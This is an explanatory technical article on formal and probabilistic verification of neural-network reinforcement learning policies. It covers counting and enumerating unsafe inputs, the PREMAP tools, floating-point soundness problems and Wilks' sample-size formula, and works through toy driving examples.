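# Probabilistic and sound verification of reinforcement learning policies

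## Policies, safety properties and the set of unsafe inputs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Training produces a policy, now usually a neural network, that assigns an action to every state. Verifying a policy means proving something about how it behaves on states that nobody has tried, normally after training and before deployment. Testing alone can't do this, because the states form a continuum and a test set includes only finitely many of them.

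These networks take a short list of numbers (distances, speeds, angles) and pass it through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and in the inner layers applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one score per action, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. The weights stay fixed after training, so the same state always leads to the same action.

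A safety property for such a policy is a pair: a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The policy violates the property if some input in X produces an output in Y. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, illustrate this with an agent that navigates by lidar, a laser range-finder, and has three outputs: y0 for forward, y1 for left, y2 for right. An obstacle stands directly ahead. X contains the lidar reading for that situation together with every reading that differs from it by at most a fixed amount in each coordinate, to allow for sensor noise. That makes X a box, with one interval per input. The forbidden outputs are those in which y0 is at least as large as both other scores, so that "forward" wins. (In this example the survey writes the condition the other way round, as the ordering it wants to hold. Its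 general definitions use Y for the unsafe outputs.)

Appending a node that computes max(y1, y2) − y0 to the network reduces its output to a single number. The property holds exactly where that number is positive, so a verifier only has to determine its sign. A proof about the pair (X, Y) still depends on human judgments that the verifier doesn't check, namely that "forward" is wrong when an obstacle is this close and how much noise X should allow.

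### One decision or a whole run

The navigation property concerns a single decision, whether the policy chooses "forward" when the obstacle is ahead. The survey calls such properties step-wise, and checking them requires only the network. A multi-step property concerns the policy and its environment together, such as whether the agent can ever collide after starting anywhere in some set of initial states. Checking it also requires a model of how the state changes after each action. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) bound both the dynamics and the network's outputs to compute a set that contains every state the system could reach over several time steps. The set is deliberately oversized, so if it contains no collision, no real trajectory over those steps ends in one, as long as the bounds on the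 dynamics are right.

A policy can be robust at every step and still fail over a long run, because small errors compound, as Marzari and colleagues warn in the survey. A policy with a step-wise violation can also be safe over a long run, if the violation is at a state the agent never visits. Most tools are nonetheless step-wise. The survey's table marks five methods as able to map out regions of inputs, and four of them are step-wise.

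### Whether, how much, where

The oldest question about a property is whether X contains any input whose output lies in Y. A verifier either reports that there is none or returns one as a counterexample. The first result settles the question, but a single counterexample leaves out most of what an engineer would want to know next.

An invented toy example illustrates the gap. A car approaches an obstacle, and its policy takes two inputs, closeness x1 and speed x2, each scaled from 0 to 1. The scales cover only situations in which the car should brake, so X is the whole unit square and the forbidden output is "accelerate". The network has a single hidden neuron, which computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − c) for some constant c. The policy accelerates when that value is positive and brakes otherwise. It therefore accelerates when the car is both close and fast, which is when accelerating is most dangerous.

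The inputs on which it goes wrong satisfy x1 + x2 > c. For c between 1 and 2 they fill a right-angled triangle in the corner of the square, with its right angle at (1, 1) and two legs of length 2 − c, so the area is

(2 − c)² / 2.

The unsafe set covers 2% of the square when c = 1.8 and 0.125% when c = 1.95. A yes-or-no verifier would report both policies as unsafe, and may well return the same counterexample for each, the corner point (1, 1). A buyer could not use these answers to choose between the policies, even though the first errs on sixteen times as many inputs as the second.

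The same problem arises in real benchmarks. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) examines a family of 45 collision-avoidance networks and a property that 34 of them violate. A yes-or-no tool gives the same answer for all 34. The paper also reports exact violation rates for some small random networks. One violates its property on 20.78% of inputs and another on 68.05%, and a yes-or-no tool would not distinguish between them.

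Marzari and colleagues ask how large the unsafe set is. They measure this by the violation rate, the number of violating inputs divided by the number of inputs in X. The inputs can be counted because a computer stores numbers to finitely many digits, which turns the box into a very fine grid; on a continuum, the violation rate is a ratio of volumes. It can be used to rank policies, and a training procedure can try to reduce it. Marzari and colleagues also interpret it as the probability of an unsafe action. This holds when inputs are distributed uniformly over X, but a policy in operation doesn't encounter states uniformly, because its own actions steer it towards some and away from others.

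Even an exact rate doesn't locate anything. Suppose two policies both err on 2% of the square, one in a single corner and the other in hundreds of specks all over it. The first calls for a simple rule at runtime ("never accelerate when close and fast"), or some extra training on that corner. The second probably calls for a new policy. The third question, enumeration, therefore asks where the violations lie. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, introduced it under the name AllDNN-Verification. Write f for the network; the answer is then the whole set

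Γ = { x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Y },

which is the unsafe set. Swap Y for the permitted outputs and the same formula gives the safe set.

Γ is a preimage, the set of all inputs that a function maps into a chosen set of outputs. Most neural network verification instead starts from a set of inputs and bounds the outputs, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PREMAP*. Working backwards from outputs to inputs gives more information, because adding up the volumes in a complete list of unsafe regions gives the violation rate, and a rate above zero settles the decision question. It also takes more computation, and all three questions are computationally hard in the worst case.

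### Branch and bound

The standard way to find such a set is branch and bound, which splits a region until each part can be classified as safe or unsafe. In the exact version that Marzari and colleagues describe for counting, the algorithm uses an ordinary yes-or-no verifier to check whether each region contains a violation. If it doesn't, the whole region is safe. If it does, the algorithm checks whether the region also contains a safe input. If it doesn't, the whole region is unsafe. If the region contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half, then adds up the unsafe pieces once every part is classified. On a small two-input network, with inputs rounded to two decimals, this gave 8,951 violations among 10,201 grid points, a rate of 87.7%.

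The toy policy with c = 1.8 illustrates the search. The first cut splits the square at x1 = 0.5. In the left half, x1 + x2 never exceeds 1.5, so that half is safe and needs no further cuts. The right half contains both safe and unsafe inputs, so the search cuts it at x2 = 0.5, then cuts the remaining mixed region at x1 = 0.75 and again at x2 = 0.75. These four cuts show that fifteen sixteenths of the square is safe, leaving only the small square where both inputs exceed 0.75. After a few more cuts, the search finds the first wholly unsafe box, with x1 from 0.9375 to 1 and x2 from 0.875 to 1, where the sum is at least 1.8125. This box covers 39% of the unsafe triangle.

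Boxes can only approximate the slanted edge as a staircase. Any box that straddles the line x1 + x2 = 1.8 contains both safe and unsafe inputs, and some of its halves will straddle the line again, however small they get. The algorithm therefore needs a minimum box size at which it stops splitting. In two dimensions, halving the side of the boxes roughly doubles the number needed along the edge. With eight inputs, the border between safe and unsafe is a seven-dimensional surface, and the same halving multiplies the number by about 2⁷ = 128. The algorithm can therefore return thousands of boxes for a region that a person could describe in one line.

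Many tools replace the two exact queries with a faster calculation of an interval that contains every value the single output node can take on the region. This is the "bound" in the name. The region is safe if the interval is entirely positive and unsafe if it is entirely negative. If the interval includes zero, the region may be mixed or the interval may just be too loose, so the tool splits the region, since smaller regions give tighter intervals.

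Some tools split on neurons instead of inputs: they treat separately the inputs for which a given ReLU is active and those for which it outputs zero. The toy policy has only one neuron, so a single cut isolates the triangle exactly, with no staircase. Splitting on neurons works less well for larger networks. On a narrow slice of the Cartpole task (described below), Zhang and colleagues needed 3 regions to cover 78.0% of the preimage when they split on inputs, and 106 regions to cover 75.3% when they split on neurons. A single cut through the input space can fix the state of many neurons at once, rather than just one as a cut on a neuron does. They still split on neurons for an image classifier with 784 inputs, because comparing candidate cuts across so many inputs can exhaust the graphics card's memory.

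### The test tasks

Six tasks recur in the experiments on these methods. Two of them have a safety property. For the other four, Zhang and colleagues instead compute the preimage of a chosen action.

| Task | What the policy does | Inputs and outputs | Hidden layers | Property or preimage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | advises an aircraft on avoiding an intruder; a family of 45 networks | 5 inputs, 5 advisories | 6 of 50 neurons | property φ2: "clear of conflict" must never score highest when the intruder is distant and much slower |
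| Mapless navigation | drives a robot to a goal without a map | 22 inputs, 5 actions | 2 of 64 | property: with an obstacle in front, one action is forbidden |
| VCAS | advises on climbing or descending to avoid an intruder; 9 networks | 4 inputs, 9 advisories | 1 of 21 | preimage of "clear of conflict" |
| Cartpole | balances a pole on a moving cart | 4 inputs, 2 actions | 2 of 64 | preimage of "push left" |
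| LunarLander | lands a craft on a pad | 8 inputs, 4 actions | 2 of 64 | preimage of "fire main engine" |
| Dubins rejoin | steers a wingman aircraft back to its leader | 8 inputs, 8 scores (4 rudder options, 4 throttle options) | 2 of 256 | preimage of the first option for both |

VCAS is a research model that is not used on any aircraft. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes it as an open-source, notional system inspired by early versions of ACAS Xa.

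The last column matters for interpreting the results. Pushing the cart left is often what the policy should do, so a large preimage on Cartpole does not indicate danger. The survey's caption for these experiments uses the term "unsafe preimage", which is misleading for all four tasks. The experiments measure how well a method can describe a region of inputs, and the mathematics is the same whether or not that region is dangerous. They are therefore fair tests of the algorithms, but they don't measure how safe these policies are.

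A sound verifier only makes claims that hold for every point in a region, so it has to keep splitting the region until it can prove each piece. On larger policies, it runs out of time or memory, or returns more pieces than anyone can use. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) ran the sound tool PREMAP on Dubins rejoin and got 1,002 regions that covered 78.7% of the preimage, after about eleven minutes. Their own sampling-based method, RF-ProVe, covered 90% with 136 boxes in about one minute, and 0.3% of the volume it returned lay outside the preimage. For someone who wants to steer a robot away from bad states, or explain to a colleague where a policy fails, 136 boxes are far more useful than a thousand. But RF-ProVe gives a weaker guarantee. It limits how much of each box may lie outside the preimage, with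 a small probability that this limit fails, and doesn't prove that every point in the box belongs.

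## What soundness means and what it costs

A verifier is sound if its conclusions are always true, and complete if it always reaches one, given enough time. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "safe" is complete. A tester who searches for a counterexample and declares the policy safe if they find none is also complete. It is hard to achieve both properties, or to stay sound while reaching conclusions often enough to be useful.

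Definitions of completeness differ slightly. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it confirms every true property, so a complete verifier may still answer "unknown" about a false one. Zhang and colleagues also require a definite answer when the property is false, as it is for an unsafe policy.

### Inner and outer bounds

When a verifier returns a set of inputs, the meaning of soundness depends on whether the set under-approximates or over-approximates the unsafe set. An under-approximation is sound if every input in it is unsafe, even if it misses other unsafe inputs. An over-approximation is sound if every input outside it is safe, even if it also contains some safe inputs.

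The toy policy from the previous section, which wrongly accelerates where x1 + x2 > 1.8, yields one of each. Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound such a network. It replaces each input by its range and carries the lowest and highest possible values through the layers. If x1 lies between 0 and 0.5 and x2 between 0 and 1, then x1 + x2 − 1.8 lies between −1.8 and −0.3. ReLU turns that whole interval into zero, so the policy can't accelerate anywhere in the box. The four cuts of the earlier search leave five boxes:

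| x1 | x2 | Range of x1 + x2 − 1.8 | Share of the square | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | −1.8 to −0.3 | 50% | safe |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −1.3 to −0.3 | 25% | safe |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.8 to −0.05 | 12.5% | safe |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.55 to −0.05 | 6.25% | safe |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | −0.3 to 0.2 | 6.25% | undecided |

The four safe boxes cover 93.75% of the square. They under-approximate the safe set, so the leftover box, which covers 6.25%, over-approximates the unsafe set. The leftover box contains the whole unsafe triangle (2% of the square), but 68% of the box is safe. The earlier search found a wholly unsafe box covering 0.78% of the square, which under-approximates the unsafe set. From these two boxes, an engineer who didn't know the triangle's area could conclude that the violation rate is between 0.78% and 6.25%.

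The right bound depends on the task. A monitor that hands control to a backup system must use the outer bound on failures, or it will let some through, though this also causes needless handovers. An engineer collecting failures for retraining needs the inner bound, because every input in it is a real failure. Proving that a policy behaves correctly on at least 90% of inputs also takes an inner bound, this time on the correct inputs. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an outer bound isn't enough because it may include inputs on which the policy is wrong.

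### From an output condition to a polytope

Interval arithmetic doesn't track how values depend on each other. Suppose two hidden neurons both copy x1, which runs from 0 to 1, and the output subtracts one copy from the other and then subtracts 0.5. The true output is always −0.5, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as unrelated and gives a range from −1.5 to 0.5. That range is correct, but it doesn't show that the output stays negative. Splitting the range of x1 in half narrows the output range for each half to [−1, 0], which is why interval methods need so much splitting to get tight bounds.

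Linear relaxation carries a formula in the inputs through the network instead of two numbers, so the two copies of x1 cancel. The obstacle is the kink in ReLU. Let z be the sum that enters a neuron, and suppose that on the current region z lies between l and u. If u is at most 0, the neuron outputs zero. If l is at least 0, it outputs z. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and two straight lines enclose it:

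αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve over the interval. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α that the verifier can set. Substituting these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, gives two linear functions of the inputs that bound the true output from below and above on the region. This technique is called linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA).

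These functions turn an output condition into a region of inputs. The true output is positive wherever the lower function is positive, so those inputs form an inner bound. The inputs where the upper function is positive form an outer bound. A single inequality cuts the box with one plane. A condition such as "clear of conflict outscores each of the four other advisories" combines four inequalities, so it cuts the box with four planes and leaves a polytope, a region with flat sides that can slant in any direction.

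A small change to the toy policy shows how much the choice of α matters. If the car accelerates only when the neuron's output exceeds 0.1, the unsafe inputs satisfy x1 + x2 > 1.9 and fill 0.5% of the square. On the undecided box, l is −0.3 and u is 0.2, so the upper line becomes 0.4z + 0.12. This exceeds 0.1 when x1 + x2 > 1.75, which gives a sound outer bound that fills 3.125% of the square. The lower line gives an inner bound that is sound for each α below but varies in size. With α = 1 it is exactly the unsafe set, with α = 0.8 it is x1 + x2 > 1.925, which covers 56% of the unsafe set, and with α = 0.5 it is empty.

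### Sound enumeration

A network is linear on any region where each ReLU stays either on or off, so the inputs in that region that satisfy a linear output condition form exactly a polytope. Matoba and Fleuret (2020) compute the whole preimage from these polytopes. Marzari and colleagues list this method as sound and complete in their survey.

The number of pieces makes this hard. A network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each has about a million on-off patterns. With only two inputs, most of these can't occur. The first layer's ten neurons cut the plane along ten lines into at most 56 pieces, and the second layer cuts each of those into at most 56, for at most 3,136 in total. Computing an exact preimage for a network of this size still took more than fifty minutes when Zhang and colleagues measured it. The 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns.

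INVPROP, a tool by Kotha and colleagues (2023), approximates the preimage instead of computing it exactly. It propagates bounds backward from the output condition to find a region of inputs that must contain the whole preimage. This outer bound can prove that an input is outside the preimage, but not that an input is inside it. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier that flags inputs unlike its training data. Inputs outside INVPROP's bound on the ordinary inputs are certified outliers, but those inside are only "probable non-outliers". Adding an inner bound makes it possible to certify non-outliers too.

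PREMAP, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, computes both bounds. For an inner bound it works as follows.

1. It computes a linear lower bound for each output inequality on the whole input box. The resulting planes cut one polytope out of the box.
2. It draws random points in each region and compares how many lie in the preimage with how many lie in the polytope. The region with the largest estimated gap in volume is next to split.
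3. It splits that region in two, either halfway along one input or where one unstable neuron switches on. For input cuts, it tries every input and keeps the cut that promises the most volume. For neuron cuts, it prefers the neuron that divides the sample most evenly.
4. It recomputes the bounds on both halves and adjusts the slopes α by gradient descent to make the polytopes larger.
5. It repeats from step 2 until the estimated coverage reaches a target or the budget runs out.

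A count of points inside a polytope has no useful gradient because each point is either in or out, so PREMAP optimises a smooth substitute that counts points near the border as partly inside. For an outer bound, it uses upper functions and makes the polytopes as small as it can. Either way, a user can stop at any time and still have a valid but looser bound.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a network that assigns a position to one of four parking lots, where the first lot is the square from 0 to 1 in both inputs. Before any splitting, one of the inner bound's inequalities is −4.12x1 + x2 + 2.98 ≥ 0. At the lot's corner (1, 1), the left side is −0.14, so the inner bound excludes the corner. The left side of the outer bound's matching inequality, −12.23x1 − x2 + 15.18 ≥ 0, is 1.95 there, so that inequality keeps the corner.

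Once neuron cuts have fixed every neuron as on or off, no relaxation is left and the bounds are exact. Zhang and colleagues prove that PREMAP with neuron cuts is therefore complete for deciding whether the output condition holds on at least a given share of inputs. For input cuts, they prove only soundness.

PREMAP returns non-overlapping general polytopes instead of boxes. Polytopes can follow a slanted border, but each takes more numbers to describe. In the Dubins rejoin task, a box needs 16 numbers, two for each of the eight inputs. The preimage involves six output inequalities, and each inequality adds a plane that takes nine more numbers.

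### The 2025 successor

Björklund and colleagues rebuilt the algorithm as PREMAP2, which uses each cut on a neuron to shrink the input box. In the original toy policy, the neuron is active only if x1 + x2 is at least 1.8. Since neither input can exceed 1, both must then be at least 0.8. This one cut reduces the search from the unit square to a box with 4% of its area, and half of that box is unsafe.

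This step helped little in tests on image classifiers, where its extra computation offset part of the benefit. The largest gain came from favouring neurons whose relaxation is loose, instead of those that divide the sample evenly. PREMAP2 also saves time by skipping slow bound computations on branches where, judging by the sample, there is nothing to gain. This is harmless for an inner bound, because dropping a branch only loses coverage. An outer bound has to keep every branch that some input might reach, even if no sampled point landed there, and the paper doesn't explain how its shortcuts handle that case.

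Björklund and colleagues ran PREMAP2 on five control policies without a graphics card, with a limit of ten minutes per run. The search stopped early if it reached 90% inner coverage or an outer bound of 110% of the preimage's size. They relaxed these thresholds to 75% and 125% for the last three policies.

| Policy | Inner bound: share of preimage covered | Time | Outer bound: size relative to preimage | Time |
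|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 100.0% | 0.2 s | 101.6% | 0.2 s |
| VCAS | 96.4% | 0.8 s | 105.8% | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 75.0% | 30 s | 119.5% | 1.6 s |
| Cartpole | 77.6% | 21 s | 123.5% | 3.1 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 46.5% | 596 s | 123.8% | 2.1 s |

For the three harder policies, outer bounds take much less time to compute than inner bounds. On Dubins rejoin, two seconds were enough to enclose the preimage fairly tightly, while ten minutes weren't enough to certify half of it from inside. Some outer bounds are easy to compute simply because the preimage fills most of the domain, so the whole domain is already a tight outer bound. Björklund and colleagues observed this on many of their image tasks.

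In the same test, the original PREMAP certified nothing on Dubins rejoin. The setup put the original at a disadvantage, because Björklund and colleagues made both versions cut on neurons, and they say input cuts may suit Cartpole and Dubins rejoin better. In the RF-ProVe experiments by Marzari and colleagues, the original reached 78.7% on Dubins rejoin. Still, these networks have at most a few hundred neurons and eight inputs, and a sound inner bound already takes minutes on the largest.

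### Coverage is an estimate

The coverage figures above are estimates, not proven values. Computing a polytope's volume exactly takes specialised tools and a lot of time, so PREMAP estimates it from random points, and it estimates the size of the true preimage the same way. Zhang and colleagues describe their guarantees as exact rather than statistical, which is right for membership, because every point of an inner polytope belongs to the preimage. But a claim that the polytopes cover 90% of the preimage depends on the sample. So does a verdict that a condition holds on at least 90% of inputs, unless someone computes the polytopes' volume exactly. The survey's table accordingly lists PREMAP among the probabilistic methods, with the guarantee "Sound / Probabilistic".

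Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that the volumes are not exact and give confidence intervals for them. They use the bootstrap, which resamples the points many times with replacement, recomputes the volume each time, and measures how much it varies. With 2,000 points, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide on most of their image tasks.

The bootstrap can miss small unsafe regions. The toy policy with c = 1.95 is unsafe on 0.125% of the square, and a sample of 2,000 random points misses that region entirely about 8% of the time. When that happens, every resample also contains no unsafe point, so the interval is [0, 0].

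An experiment with a small income classifier shows the difference between a sound claim about a region and an estimate of how much probability it contains. PREMAP2 split on both of the network's hidden neurons, which made its regions exact, so the inner and outer bounds coincided. It still estimated the share of men with a predicted high income at 69.5%, with a spread of 1.5 points, while another tool, ProbSpec, bounded that share between 67.8% and 68.8%. PREMAP2 was weighting inputs by how common they are in a model of the population, which reduced its effective sample size to about 7% of the nominal size. The same option would let an engineer weight states by how often a policy visits them, which answers an objection to raw volume from the previous section. The estimate would be noisier, but the regions would stay sound under any weighting.

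### Why the cost is hard to avoid

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. Counting the violations is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. The NP-completeness result doesn't automatically imply this, so Marzari and colleagues prove it in their counting paper by showing that the reduction in Katz's proof preserves the number of solutions.

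The construction starts from 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about true-or-false variables. A formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or", and a solution must make every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is then 1 − x, and a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

This equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The last layer adds up the clauses, so with n clauses the output is n exactly when the formula is true. If the property forbids the output n, the violating inputs are exactly the formula's solutions. For the single clause "a or b or not c", seven of the eight inputs violate the property (all except a = 0, b = 0, c = 1). A fast method for counting violations would therefore also count solutions quickly, a problem that Valiant showed to be #P-complete in 1979.

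The match depends on inputs being exactly 0 or 1. If the inputs are continuous, a = b = c = 0.5 also makes the clause's neuron output 1, but that point doesn't correspond to a solution. Marzari and colleagues therefore assume discrete inputs, and argue that a fine enough grid extends the result to intervals. Enumeration on such a grid is at least as hard as counting, because it also gives the count.

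Both results describe the worst case, and a given policy can be much easier to analyze. Marzari and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, a widely used yes-or-no verifier built on linear relaxation, on ACAS Xu property φ2. It found violations in three networks in about 8 seconds each and proved two others safe in 74 and 85 seconds. Their exact counter didn't finish within 24 hours on any of the networks they list as violating that property. On small random networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the counter took between three and four hours with two inputs and more than 24 hours with five. These 2023 timings come from a single desktop computer, and the counter relied on a 2018 verifier, so today's tools would probably do better, but faster hardware alone would not bring counting times down to those of the yes-or-no verifier.

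In the ACAS Xu runs, one of the two networks that α,β-CROWN proved safe, number 3.3, is also on the paper's list of 34 violating networks, so one of the entries must be wrong. The paper's probabilistic estimate doesn't show which, because its interval for that network's violation rate runs from 0% to 2.54%, and ruling out the last few violations requires a sound proof.

### Floating-point arithmetic

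All these proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Processors, graphics cards and software libraries add in different orders, and on some of them the order varies from run to run.

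Szász and colleagues argue that this means a guarantee proved for the verified network may not hold for the deployed one. Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding errors and so correctly bound the value that exact arithmetic would give, but the deployed network computes a slightly different value. Szász and colleagues prove that if the order of addition is unknown, an interval computed in one order can fail to contain the result of another. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because it still bounds the exact value rather than the deployed network's. They also show that linear relaxation has the same weakness, since for a plain sum it reduces to interval arithmetic.

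To test this in practice, they tampered with a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on numerical precision or the order of addition. Some versions got 98.11% of test images right in one computing environment and 0.11% in another. They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration missed the tampering in at least two networks. PREMAP and PREMAP2 weren't tested, but they get their bounds from the same CROWN family of methods as two of the tools that failed, so they presumably share the problem.

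This matters more if an attacker may have supplied the network, since the attacker can exploit it. For an honestly trained policy, rounding should change the decision only at inputs where two actions score almost equally. In the toy policy, those are the points where x1 + x2 differs from 1.8 by about 10⁻¹⁶. The sabotaged network that was hardest to detect also never misbehaved in any environment tested. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because nobody can list every order of operations that a complex system might use.

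They describe when a verifier could be sound in deployment, but they don't offer one. If the deployed system always adds in the same order, at a known precision, bound propagation that follows the same order and rounding rules is sound. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors, is another option. Standard numerical analysis suggests a cruder fix. Whatever the order, the rounding error of a sum of n numbers is at most roughly (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. If the precision is known, a verifier could require each result to exceed zero by such a margin. The margin is tiny for weights of ordinary size. For weights as large as 2⁵³, like those in the sabotaged networks, it would be so wide that the verifier would have to correctly answer "unknown".

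All this narrows the contrast with probabilistic methods, but the main difference remains. Both kinds of method only estimate coverage. Sampling has an advantage with rounding because it runs the network itself, and if it does so on the deployed hardware and software, its results include the rounding that occurs there. But if the network wasn't built to exploit rounding errors, a sound tool can be wrong about whether an input belongs to the region only within rounding distance of the border. A probabilistic tool may accept a region in which, say, half a percent of the inputs are misclassified, without locating them. Those inputs could form a single pocket well inside the region, and the policy's own actions could lead it there.

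## What a probabilistic guarantee says

A typical probabilistic guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, at least 99.5% of a given input region is safe. The 99.5% means that the policy produces a forbidden output for at most one input in 200 from the region. The confidence is below 100% because the verifier tests a random sample of inputs, which may not be representative. Verification papers use "probabilistic" for both numbers, and also for the chance that a system with random behaviour fails.

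### What is random

In some problems the environment is random. Suppose the car from the earlier sections always brakes when it should, but the road is icy. Each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and the car crashes if its first two attempts both fail. The probability of a crash is 0.01², or 0.0001. This number is calculated from the model of the road rather than estimated from samples, so it is exact if the model is correct. The same kind of calculation works for a policy that picks its actions at random. Marzari and colleagues' survey gives the example of a 2019 framework by Hasanbeig and colleagues, which computes bounds on the probability that a run satisfies a rule about its whole course, such as never colliding before it reaches the goal.

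In other problems the policy is a fixed function and only its input is random. The verifier then bounds the probability of an unsafe output, which equals the violation rate when inputs are uniformly distributed. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute upper and lower bounds on such probabilities and tighten them by splitting the input space. The previous section's bounds on the toy policy's violation rate, 0.78% and 6.25%, are of this kind and hold with certainty. Some requirements only make sense as statements about probability, because no single input can violate them. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a hiring network that should accept disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as advantaged ones.

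Finally, the verifier can be random. It runs the network on randomly sampled inputs and draws a conclusion about all the others. Such a conclusion can't be strictly sound, because the sample may have missed inputs that refute it. Boetius and colleagues call these methods "probably sound", because their proofs are valid only with a certain probability. One example is ε-ProVe, the sampling method that Marzari and colleagues published in 2024 for enumerating safe regions.

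The survey's table lists the guarantee as "Probabilistic" for both the Hasanbeig framework and the sampling-based enumeration tools, so an engineer can't tell from the label alone whether a claim could be false. The label also doesn't mean that a method is fast. Boetius and colleagues report that their sound algorithm compares favourably with ε-ProVe at computing violation rates. In an ACAS Xu case study, it took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier sound tool took 33 minutes.

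### The sample-size formula

Take one region, and let p be the share of its volume that is safe. A point drawn uniformly from the region is safe with probability p, so n independent draws are all safe with probability pⁿ. If more than 1 − R of the region is unsafe, p is below R and this probability is below Rⁿ. The verifier therefore chooses n so that Rⁿ is at most δ. Taking logarithms gives n ln R ≤ ln δ, and dividing by ln R, which is negative, reverses the inequality:

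n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

If all n draws are safe, the verifier reports that at least a fraction R of the region is safe. If the true safe fraction is below R, the probability that the verifier reports this is less than δ.

For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, the ratio is 6.908 / 0.005013 = 1,378.1, so 1,379 draws are enough. The formula doesn't include the number of neurons or inputs, so a larger network makes each draw slower but doesn't increase the number of draws needed.

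When R is close to 1, n is roughly ln(1/δ) / (1 − R). At R = 0.995, making δ ten times smaller therefore adds only 459 draws, whereas making the allowed unsafe share ten times smaller (R = 0.9995) takes ten times as many draws, 13,813. At R = 1 the formula divides by zero, and no finite sample is enough.

The result goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks, who in 1942 studied tolerance limits, bounds that enclose a given share of a population with a given confidence. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* credits him with the first satisfactory solution for a population whose distribution is unknown. Wilks worked with numbers instead of safe-or-unsafe verdicts. If n values are drawn from any continuous distribution, then with probability 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of the population lies at or above the smallest of them. In verification, the values are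 the outputs of the single node that is positive wherever the property holds. If the smallest sampled output is positive, so is every output above it, and the formula for n is the same. Since the result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, it applies to a neural network, whose outputs rarely follow a standard distribution.

*Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) restates the general version, in which the analyst may use other values in the ordered sample than the smallest. The share of the population beyond the second-smallest value, or between the smallest and the largest, follows a Beta distribution with parameters n − 1 and 2. The probability that this share is less than R is then

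Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹,

and with the same R and δ as before, n rises from 1,379 to 1,843. A verifier needs this larger sample if it wants to bound the outputs from both sides at once, or if it wants to tolerate one unsafe draw and still make its claim.

### The formula applied to the toy policy

We know the exact area of the toy policy's unsafe triangle for every c, so we can check the formula against it. The table gives the chance that 1,379 draws from the whole square are all safe, for several values of c.

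| c | Unsafe share of the square | Is "at least 99.5% safe" true? | Chance that all 1,379 draws are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2% | no | about 1 in 1.3 trillion |
| 1.86 | 0.98% | no | about 1 in 800,000 |
| 1.9 | 0.5% | yes, just | 0.1% |
| 1.95 | 0.125% | yes | 18% |
| 1.99 | 0.005% | yes | 93% |

At c = 1.8, the draws practically never miss the triangle. At c = 1.95, about 18% of runs draw no points from it, and a verifier that follows this rule would then list the entire square as safe. The guarantee still holds, because it only requires 99.5% of the square to be safe, and 99.875% is. In the output of such a tool, "safe" is shorthand for this weaker guarantee, which allows a small part of the region to be unsafe.

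In the other 82% of runs at c = 1.95, the verifier draws an unsafe input and makes no claim, even though the square meets the 99.5% limit. If it drew 1,843 inputs and allowed one to be unsafe, it would accept the square 33% of the time instead of 18%. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* (Porter, 2019) discusses when analysts might need such higher-rank versions of the formula. They are less attractive for a safety verifier, because it would be returning a region where it had already found an unsafe input, when it could split the region instead.

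The table also shows that regions that pass wrongly are usually only slightly over the limit. A region whose unsafe share is just over the limit passes about once in a thousand runs, and one with twice the allowed share passes about once in a million.

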